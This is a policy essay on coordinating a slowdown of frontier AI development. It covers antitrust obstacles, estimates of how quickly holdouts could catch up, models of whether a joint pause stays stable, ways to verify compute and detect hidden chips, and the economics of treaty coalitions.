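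Safety may not be an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. In the 1970s the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't customers. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

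Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. They argue that a slowdown could harm paid subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Even if the plaintiffs lose, executives now have a reason to say less in public about slowing down, which makes it harder for rivals to form the expectations about one another that sustain pacing.

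The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse." Some people think no exemption is necessary. One position put to contributors in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that courts can already distinguish genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation from collusion.

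Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either. He suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission publish guidance on when a joint pause would get the more lenient test. A law requiring developers to stop at specified capability levels would settle the antitrust question more clearly, since companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. It would also bind any American developer that refused to join a pact, but he sees no sign that Congress is about to pass such a law.

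### Investors and incumbents

A company that slows down still has to pay for its chips. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. They argue that investors have bet on rapid development and won't let the companies slow down. Roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on optimism about AI, according to Axios, so the pressure extends well beyond the companies' own shareholders.

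A company could reply that it would keep selling its existing models and use its chips to run them. If its main rivals slowed too, it would lose fewer customers than if it slowed alone. Some investors might welcome lower spending on training. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubted that spending billions on a race for the largest models was the best sales pitch. These commercial advantages may reassure investors, but they also give everyone else a reason to suspect a cartel.

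Critics have accused Anthropic of this most often. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that his company was winning the race. Karpf's summary of the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO." *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), by the blogger Rod Trent, compared the word "frontier" to a moat that protects the leaders from competitors. The Federal Trade Commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

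Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on how the limit works. If each company may improve its models by only a certain amount a year, the leader stays ahead for as long as the agreement lasts. If the limit is a ceiling on capability that rises as safety research progresses, the leader has to wait at the ceiling while the others catch up, as happens in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. A leader that proposed a shared ceiling would be giving up part of its advantage, which would be a better sign of sincerity than calling for everyone to slow by the same amount.

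A ceiling would still make it harder for a start-up to overtake the established companies, and the cost of evaluators and audits would burden small developers most. An agreement could exempt these developers while they remain well below the frontier, but it would need a clear rule for when the exemption ends.

### Whether companies should decide

Another objection is that even a sincere and legal agreement would let a few executives choose how much risk everyone else should bear, and they could change their minds when competition became fiercer. Karpf argues that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. The US congressman Josh Gottheimer supported the employees' petition but also called for "clear,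 mandatory rules" in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

Voluntary agreements can lead to laws. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an agreement among banks and later became compulsory. A company also doesn't have to wait for its rivals or violate antitrust law to publish who has the authority to stop a dangerous project. But an evaluator who can only publish a warning can't stop a company from ignoring it.

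Amodei's November essay moved closer to his critics by asking for legislation. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't think obeying them should protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed on both points but called Anthropic's safety standards "still woefully inadequate." He also objected that Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence in order to set an example for everyone else, which encourages its rivals to race too.

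An American law would cover every developer in the country, including those that would never sign a pact, but it would leave out Chinese developers. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed because China was determined to race, he recommends resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

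## How soon holdouts catch up

In September, Amodei wanted an extra year or two, far less than the many years of slower development that Lifland thinks safety requires. They could agree on who would join a slowdown and still disagree about whether it was worth having.

Any partial coalition gains time only until somebody outside it builds what its members have given up. The four views first disagree about how much time is needed. A few months might be enough for supporters of a pact among companies, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that might have to last decades.

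### A simple estimate

Suppose the leaders stop, and holdouts can muster a fraction *f* of the compute that the leaders' best model took to develop. Algorithms keep improving, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. If efficiency improves *g*-fold a year, then after *t* years the same model takes only 1/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> of the original compute. The holdouts catch up when that figure has fallen to *f*:

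*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*)

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses a *g* of 3 under current conditions and 1.5 under an agreement like MIRI's, which would restrict research into algorithms. If the holdouts' number of chips also grows by a factor of *h* each year, *g* × *h* replaces *g*. The table gives the number of years until the holdouts catch up.

| Holdouts' compute, as a share of what the frontier took | *g* = 3 | *g* = 3, and holdouts' chips double yearly | *g* = 1.5 |
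|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| 1% | 4.2 | 2.6 | 11.4 |

Recruiting more members delays the holdouts less than one might expect. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* = 3 each year, halving the holdouts' compute adds about seven and a half months to their delay, regardless of the coalition's size. Lowering *g* to 1.5 makes the whole delay 2.7 times as long, but if the holdouts' chips also double every year, the delay returns to what it was with *g* at 3.

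The fraction *f* is measured against a single developer's compute, not the world's. A holdout with 1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 had roughly a tenth of what OpenAI was using. With *g* at 3, it would need about two years to catch up, rather than the four years implied by setting *f* to 1%. Together, the countries other than the United States and China had more compute than any single developer was using, so if they had pooled their chips, a lack of compute wouldn't have held them back.

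The estimate leaves out shortages of staff and know-how, which would slow most holdouts. Holdouts would also progress more slowly if the leaders stopped publishing research and releasing models that others can learn from. However, a holdout that stole the leader's model would catch up immediately. The formula gives the time to reach the frozen frontier, but the danger may begin above or below that point. If a dangerous system takes ten times the compute of the frontier model, holdouts need another 2.1 years with *g* at 3.

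### How far behind the others are

In late 2025, MIRI guessed that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American halt. If China halted too, it guessed that the next closest developer anywhere would take a couple of years. By the formula, with *g* at 3, a holdout two years behind has about a ninth of the leader's compute.

Newer estimates of the Chinese lag are similar. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's best models were behind by "several months or more," and Finke put the lag at seven months. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead at four to eight months. But it estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers would then have less to copy.

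The formula gives a similar answer. China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. If its compute keeps growing at the world rate of 3.3-fold a year and efficiency triples each year, China needs ten months to reach an American frontier that has stopped advancing. If efficiency improves only 1.5-fold a year, because China has less American work to learn from, it needs fifteen months.

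These figures apply only if China tries to catch up. Chan described its policymakers as more interested in applying AI across the economy than in reaching artificial general intelligence. Their priorities might change if an American halt put the lead within reach.

The AI Futures Project thinks a year would be enough to reduce the risk substantially if the United States used it well, and that the country could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. American companies can't yet keep out a determined government's spies, so if the United States raced ahead, China might steal the same capabilities almost immediately. Slowing down and improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead.

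Estimated catch-up times are shorter for companies. Suppose every leading developer except Meta had halted at the end of 2025. Meta was using about 57% as much compute as OpenAI, so with *g* at 3 it would have needed six months to catch up. If SpaceXAI had been the only one to continue, it would have needed almost a year. Either company could have halved its time by adding chips at the world rate. A pact that leaves out one large American developer therefore gains less time than one that leaves out China, unless that developer lacks the skill to use its chips well.

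### A follower that copies the leader

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models copying separately from a follower's own research. In the model, a leading country is six months ahead of its rival. Capability runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

The follower advances at speed *a* through its own research. It also closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader halts with a gap of *G*, and *a* stays constant, the catch-up time is

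*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

For example, suppose the gap is 29 units, and the follower closes 1 unit a month through its own research and, at first, another 3.9 through diffusion. At that combined speed, it would catch up in about six months. But diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, because there is less left to copy. By the end the follower is advancing by only about 1 unit a month, so catching up takes twelve months in total.

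Gan took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time as inputs from the AI Futures Project's estimates and calculated how much copying would reconcile them. Copying would have to account for about 80% of the follower's initial progress. That share would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag, but nobody has measured the true share.

A leader can slow down instead of halting or racing. In the model, it can cut capability research from 50% of its compute to about 0.85% and still finish first. But at that pace the follower catches up just as the leader finishes, which leaves no time to respond to a surprise.

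### Why a joint pause becomes harder to keep

If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same, but their chips keep accumulating. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more chips, so it needs less time to reach the leader's frozen frontier. That time is the leader's response window, in which the leader must discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

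Whether the two governments comply depends on what they expect to gain. Gan gives each of them these payoffs:

- 2.5 if both comply
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

Cheating is worth 3.2 if it goes undetected, but only 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time, because a race follows. Once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%, the expected value of cheating falls to about 2.5, which is no better than complying.

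Neither government will pay more for inspection than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At Gan's baseline cost, that pays for inspectors who would take 18 months on average to find a continuing violation. They would need 6.89 months to have a 32% chance of finding it. If the follower could catch up in less than this critical window, the inspection needed to deter it would cost more than the agreement is worth.

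| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Value of cooperating after paying for inspection (racing is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the two governments would no longer cooperate voluntarily. Halving the cost of inspection delays that point to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent them from ever agreeing. If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering the cheating, voluntary cooperation ends earlier, at month 10.9. Compute that doubles every three months instead of six has the same effect.

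The more evenly matched the two countries are, the less time they have. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If the cost were half that, an agreement would be possible, at least at first.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The results depend heavily on these payoffs. The game gives a race a 40% chance of catastrophe, while the scenario behind the rest of the model implies 80%. With the higher figure, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than start such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a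 milder version of the scenario, where racing carries a 28% risk, an agreement is worth so little that it fails almost immediately.

The mechanism is more believable than the dates because it doesn't depend on the assumed payoffs. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, a secret project can catch up faster. A treaty that also capped chip production would stop the catch-up time from shrinking.

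#### Plan A's five-year pause

In Plan A, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, but every date in Gan's examples comes well before the end of a pause that long. One way to delay these dates is to require both countries to do the same amount of safety research. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, which moves the date from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

Plan A differs from Gan's example in ways that have opposing effects. Its research transparency would probably make the two countries more alike. For equal rivals, Gan's result depends on how large a secret lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement holds at the baseline cost, but if it takes twelve, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

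On the other hand, each side in Plan A could destroy the other's AI hardware, which is a harsher penalty than a race. If a side caught cheating ended up with 0 instead of 1.0, the critical window would fall to 4.4 months and cooperation would last until about month 30. That is still only half of Plan A's pause, and it assumes that the injured side would carry out the attack. To last the full five years, the deal would also need much cheaper inspection or slower growth in chips.

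### When only one side slows down

Gan also simulated a leader that slows down while its follower races. The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. The middle column assumes the danger ends when the first country reaches the top capability level, perhaps because it can then defend against the other's systems. The last column assumes the follower remains dangerous until it reaches that level too.

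| What the leader does | Danger ends with the first arrival | Follower remains dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Slows whenever its monthly risk would exceed a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

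If the danger ends with the first arrival, the last two policies make the world less safe than racing does, even though they make the leader safer. The leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65% with the risk ceiling and to 68% with the older models. But both policies slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most capable, so the follower catches up and the world has two very dangerous projects instead of one.

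This is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which considers a risk ceiling the ideal regulation and also suggests limiting AI research to models at least nine months old. It wants most of the delay to come late, when AI is most dangerous and most useful for safety research. But it would let the United States speed up if China got close, whereas the leader in Gan's simulation sticks to its policy.

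A 12-month pause by the leader alone does far better than either, and a joint pause of the same length lowers the risk only slightly further, to 27%. An agreement helps by allowing a longer pause. A leader pausing alone would lose its lead after 12 months, while a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%. If the follower remains dangerous after the leader finishes, the same 24-month joint pause leaves a risk of 79%, mostly because the follower does less safety research.

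### How much compute inspectors must account for

The catch-up formula also applies to members that cheat, based on the chips they can hide. Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% would have been about 257,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Even if inspectors missed much less than that, they could still miss a serious project. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. If someone does, inspectors could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares these sizes with the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

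| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world compute | Years to catch up, *g* = 3 | Years to catch up, *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.06% | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| 257,000 | 1.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 |

Tracking 98.5% of chips could protect a pause of nearly five years if efficiency gains slow to 1.5-fold a year and one government holds all the missing chips. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, inspectors would have to account for 99.96% of the world's chips, leaving no more than about 7,000 missing, to hold back a secret project for five years.

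Holding untracked chips to a fixed percentage of the world's stock also becomes less protective as the stock grows. If the world has ten times as many chips, the untracked 1.5% is ten times as large, while the frontier stays frozen.

#### Finding hidden chips

Electricity use is one of the better clues to a secret AI project. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). That would be conspicuous on most grids, but some naval reactors can produce as much, so a government might generate the power secretly. Each year, chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before, which makes a project of a given capability easier to hide.

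A cheat could instead split its training among hundreds of small sites. Parshall examined sites with 16 H100s, about the most that MIRI's agreement would leave unregistered. Each site draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American homes, and runs day and night. That load would stand out on a household meter and usually on a business's meter. The Canadian utility BC Hydro faced a similar problem with cannabis growers, who were stealing electricity at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power entering and leaving different parts of its network.

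A small site is harder to find behind the meter of a factory that uses at least five times as much power. Inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States would need about as many visits as the roughly 30,000 workplace-safety inspections it already carries out each year. These methods suit a government looking for cheats among its own companies, but a government that is itself cheating can falsify the grid data.

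Informants and records of where each chip goes may be more useful against a government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes both as potentially effective even when development is spread across many small clusters. But tracking chips doesn't stop secret work on algorithms, which raises *g* for every hidden chip. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including several for finding covert projects.

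### How quickly inspectors must catch a cheat

Prohibited training at a declared data centre is much easier to catch. A developer might claim to be running existing models for customers while training a new one, but training makes power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds most such runs within a day. About one in seven runs using the best method of concealment still went undetected after a day, but that method needed 93% more compute.

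Parshall allows inspectors two years to find hidden sites. Under an agreement like MIRI's, a training run that takes much longer than that isn't worth starting, because a later run with better methods and hardware would overtake it. Two years is enough to catch a small project that needs that long to finish, but it is far too long in Gan's model, where the leader must detect the cheating and restart before its rival catches up. In that model, a secret advance that begins a year into the pause succeeds in 8.6 months, so inspectors who find it after ten months are too late.

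Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyze the same problem in terms of the chance of winning. They value continued cooperation at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing at 0. Racing also carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with 0. If the first country to cheat wins with probability *P*, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × *P*, which is less than the value of cooperating when *P* is below about 0.74.

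Immediate detection would keep *P* near 0.5, and every month of undetected progress raises it. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit on *P* falls to 0.56, and inspectors would have to catch a violation almost immediately. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic and can make cheating look less tempting than it is.

Both models cover only what would deter a government that weighs its gains and losses. In Gan's baseline, inspection good enough to deter cheating would still miss 68% of attempts until it was too late. Someone who thinks one successful attempt could be fatal will want much more inspection. Cutting that share to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much. Each of the two governments would have to spend 5.2 to protect a gain of 1.5, so neither would agree voluntarily.

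Better technology could reduce the burden, but the most useful tools are the furthest from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) includes meters built into chips and cryptographic records of training among these tools. It cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to be in enough chips. The total is five and a half to eight years, while Plan A allows one or two years to develop its verification technology. If governments had to act before the tools were ready, the AI Futures Project expects that each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time.

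## When a partial coalition holds together and grows

Inspectors can deter a member from cheating, but they can't make a state join. A state that never signs breaks no promise, and it still enjoys much of the safety that the members' compliance provides. Economists have studied this problem since the 1990s, mostly for environmental treaties, and their models give a size at which a coalition stops shrinking. Other researchers have looked for the size at which a coalition starts to grow by itself.

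### Ten states and a costly promise

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that treaties no outside authority can enforce achieve little when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) reaches a similar conclusion with much simpler mathematics. In its model, each state either complies or doesn't. In the simplest case, complying lowers a state's payoff by *c*, and each state that complies raises every state's payoff, including its own, by *b*. If *k* states comply, each of them gets *bk* − *c* and each outsider gets *bk*.

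Suppose there are ten states, and each one that complies loses 10 but provides a benefit of 3 to every state, including itself. No state would comply alone, because it would lose 10 to gain 3. If all ten complied, each would gain 30 and lose 10, leaving it 20 better off. The table shows the cases in between.

| States complying | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's gain | What a member gets by leaving |
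|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 0, because the other two give up |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0, because the other three give up |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 | 24 |
| 10 | 20 | none outside | 27 |

Only the coalition of four is stable. Three states would each get 9 at a cost of 10, so they would stop complying. Each of the four therefore stays, because if it left, the agreement would collapse and it would lose its gain of 2. A fifth state stays out because it already gets 12 without complying, while joining would raise that to 15 at a cost of 10, leaving it with 5.

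The four members' restraint is worth a total of 80 to the ten states, and the six outsiders get 72 of that. Full compliance would be worth 200. If the aim were a halt that works only when nine states comply, a coalition of four would achieve nothing.

In general, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number above *c*/*b*. This has a perverse consequence: if the cost stays at 10, raising the benefit tends to shrink the coalition.

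| Benefit to each state per complier | Stable coalition, out of ten | Total gain if all comply | Share of that gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 50 | 70% |
| 3 | 4 | 200 | 40% |
| 6 | 2 | 500 | 20% |

When each state's restraint is worth more to the others, fewer states are needed to make an agreement worthwhile for its members, so more states can stop contributing. Barrett concluded that nearly universal agreements sustain themselves only when there is little to gain from them. This conclusion depends partly on the simple payoffs he assumed. With more general payoffs, large coalitions can be stable even when a lot is at stake.

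#### Why the members can't just threaten to quit

The ten states could try to prevent free riding by agreeing that if anyone leaves, everyone else will stop complying too. A state that left would then lose 20. But if one did leave, the other nine would each get 17 by continuing to comply and nothing by carrying out the threat. They would agree to continue, and the state that left would get 27. Barrett's treaties must survive this kind of renegotiation, so they can't rely on threats that members would be better off not carrying out.

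A milder punishment has the same problem. Suppose a state that cheated for a year must comply alone the next year while the others take the year off. Each of the others gets 3 in that year. In a coalition of four, each would get only 2 by forgiving the cheat and returning to full compliance, so they prefer to punish. In a coalition of five, each would get 5 by forgiving, so they would forgive, and the limit is again four states.

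Barrett also found that a treaty that can stop its members from leaving can easily stop them from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. This assumes that the other members notice the cheating. A hidden AI project may take years to find, so cheating on an AI treaty is a separate problem and may be harder to prevent than withdrawal.

#### Where AI differs from the model

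Barrett's ten states are identical, and each one's restraint adds the same amount of safety, but some AI risks have a threshold. Suppose the first eight states to comply achieve nothing, and the ninth brings every state a benefit of 30. A coalition of nine is then stable, since each member gets a net 20 and would lose it by leaving. The prospects for an AI halt are much better here than in the first table, but only if everyone knows that nine states are needed.

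Competition can raise the number of members a coalition needs to be stable. A climate free rider mostly fails to help, while an AI holdout may take customers from those who comply. If each outsider lowers each member's payoff by 1.5, a coalition of four or five is no longer worth joining, and the smallest stable one has six members. The resulting agreement is larger but harder to start, because six governments must join at once instead of four.

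A state that can commit itself first also has an advantage. If the ten decide in turn, the first six stay out and the last four have to join or get nothing. A government that expects a deal to happen anyway therefore has a reason to announce early that it won't sign.

### Letting the treaty wait for enough members

An activation threshold can change these incentives. If the treaty in the worked case took effect only once all ten states had ratified it, a state that refused would get nothing instead of 27, so it would do better by joining. A threshold of seven would make a coalition of seven stable for the same reason.

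Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) found in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* that states may agree to a minimum participation clause even when some of them intend to free ride by not signing. In their model, states first agree on the minimum, then each decides whether to sign, and then they choose their policies.

The worked case suggests why. If no state knows whether it will end up inside the coalition, and all have the same chance, each can expect to gain 8 from a minimum of four members, 14 from a minimum of seven and 20 from a minimum of ten, so all should vote for ten. A state that is sure it can stay outside would prefer a minimum of nine, which would give it 27. The clause is therefore easier to agree on early, before governments know whether the others need them to join, but in AI the United States and China already know that they are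 indispensable.

The clause also has to be believable. If nine states ratified a treaty that needed ten, they would be tempted to amend it and start without the tenth. Barrett noted that most treaties end up with more parties than the minimum they require, and suggested that the clause usually helps states coordinate rather than stopping free riders. An AI company that says it will pause only if every rival does is hard to believe for the same reason, unless pausing without the last rival would leave the company worse off than not pausing.

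#### What happened when people voted on the minimum

*The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) tested this with 72 people in groups of six. Each person began each round with 10 units of money. Contributing cost all 10 and gave each of the six people about 4.5. The group first voted on how many members a coalition needed, and the number with the most votes was used. Each person then decided whether to join, and could see how many others had joined. If too few joined, nobody contributed.

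In half of the groups, every contribution helped, so the best coalition included all six members. People understood this well and cast 61% of their votes for a minimum of six, which became the rule in 72% of rounds. When it did, the full coalition usually formed.

In the other groups, contributions after the third were worthless, so the best coalition had three members and left three people to free ride. Results were much worse:

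- Three became the minimum in only 49% of rounds, and six in 26%.
- When the minimum was three, a coalition of exactly three formed only about half the time.
- Across all rounds, the best coalition formed 23% of the time, and the wasteful coalition of six formed 18% of the time.

With equal payoffs, a member of a three-person coalition ended the round with 13.5 and a free rider with 23.5. If the coalition failed, everyone kept 10. Some people gave up a gain of 3.5 to keep free riders from gaining 13.5. A few had voted for a minimum of three, then refused to join when the coalition needed them. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that these voters had hoped to free ride and found membership too unfair to accept.

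*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports experiments of the same kind and concludes that fairness concerns can impede agreements whose membership rules allow free riding. Any agreement designed to work with most developers rather than all of them has such rules.

#### How the free riders' advantage matters

McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, measured how much the free riders' advantage matters. Using groups of ten, they varied how many people a coalition needed to be worthwhile and how much more the free riders earned than the members. If everyone had cared only about money, a coalition would have formed every time. The table shows how often one formed in 52 attempts for each version.

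| Members needed | Free riders' extra earnings | Coalitions that formed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 96% |
| 6 | 7 | 87% |
| 3 | 15 | 75% |
| 6 | 15 | 62% |

Doubling the free riders' advantage cut the success rate by 21 to 25 percentage points. Requiring more members also seemed to lower it slightly, perhaps because larger groups are harder to coordinate. McEvoy and Stranlund had expected this requirement to help, because fewer people would be left to free ride.

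The participants were students playing for small sums, and company directors may care less about fairness and more about profit. But voters and legislators have to accept a treaty, and they may well object to a halt that leaves a foreign rival free to continue, even if the halt would make their own country safer. An agreement could reduce this resentment by making it less profitable to stay out, for example with tariffs on non-members, as in a climate club.

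### When nobody knows how many are enough

A coalition with just enough members to succeed holds together because each member knows it is essential. In AI, nobody knows how many members are enough. Estimates of the danger from one holdout vary enormously, and so do estimates of how capable a system must be before it is dangerous.

Barrett and another economist, Astrid Dannenberg, studied the effect of such uncertainty in a climate experiment. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the experiment in detail. Groups of ten people bought poker chips to prevent a catastrophe. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each player €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15.

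When the threshold was known to be 150, each player could do a fair share for €6 and save €15. In other versions, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere in a range around 150. The players discussed targets and made pledges before buying, but neither was binding.

The third column below shows what one additional expensive chip was worth to its buyer if the group's total was already inside the range. This value is the €0.05 payment plus the reduction in the buyer's expected loss.

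| Threshold | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% | about €15 if it completes the total |
| 145 to 155 | 40% | €1.55 |
| 140 to 160 | 0% | €0.80 |
| 135 to 165 | 0% | €0.55 |
| 100 to 200 | 0% | €0.20 |

Cooperation collapsed once an extra chip was worth less to the player contributing it than it cost. The last chip needed to reach a known threshold prevents disaster, but when the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, an extra chip only makes disaster slightly less likely, so each player leaves it to the others. The amount of money players could lose was the same in every version of the game.

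For AI, a known threshold would mean general agreement that a halt works with nine developers and fails with eight. If a halt might need anywhere from four to ten, a developer deciding whether to join can tell itself that its choice probably won't matter. The experiment suggests that this uncertainty could break up a coalition even if every member believes the danger is real.

#### Whether a warning helps

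Uncertainty might shrink as the danger gets closer. Hurlstone and his colleagues tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each person had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left.

Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, two thirds of the groups that knew only the range got an unexpected warning that narrowed it. The percentages below are the share of groups that contributed at least $120, the average threshold in every version.

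| What the group knew | Groups contributing at least $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| $84 to $156 after the warning | 40% |
| $108 to $132 after the warning | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Its effect on success is less certain, because with only ten groups in each version, the difference between success rates of 30% and 70% was not statistically significant. The vaguer warning had little effect on contributions or success.

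Even after the precise warning, only 20% of groups reached the $132 total that would have made them completely safe, which would have cost each person $22. Hurlstone and colleagues also note that in this kind of experiment, when the threshold is uncertain, people tend to pledge less than they say the group needs and then contribute less than they pledged.

Better tests of dangerous capabilities could therefore help a coalition hold together, as well as help it decide when to act. The tests would have to be very precise, because the helpful warning located the danger to within 10%, and no forecast of dangerous AI is anywhere near that precise.

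### When outsiders start to want in

So far every extra member has made staying outside more attractive. For a coalition to grow by itself, each new member must instead give the next one a stronger reason to join. The proposed coalition of middle powers relies on access to members' markets, which could have this effect.

Suppose that in the ten-state case each pair of members also trades, which is worth 1.25 to each of them, and outsiders are excluded. The coalition then has two stable sizes, three and ten. A coalition of four or five shrinks to three, because the trade isn't yet worth the cost of complying. A coalition of seven or more grows to ten. A coalition of six could shrink or grow, since members would gain by leaving and outsiders would gain by joining.

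An organiser who stopped at five members might conclude that the idea had failed, even though two more would have brought in everyone else. Nobody can measure the benefits of an AI agreement well enough to say whether it has a tipping threshold, or where that threshold is.

#### Starting in one region

*A well-timed shift from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* (Karatayev, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2021) simulates a way to get past the early stage. The basic model has eight groups of 18 countries. Cutting emissions costs a country more than it gains, but once the countries that make cuts have enough support, they can penalise those that don't. About 5% of decisions are random, to represent events such as a disaster that suddenly makes climate policy popular.

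When countries tried only for a global agreement, they never reached the 50% support it needed. Regional agreements did better because some region would reach a majority by chance, and its penalties then kept that majority in place. The policy spread slowly from these regions. It spread more than twice as fast when countries switched to a global agreement once 40% of them were making the cuts.

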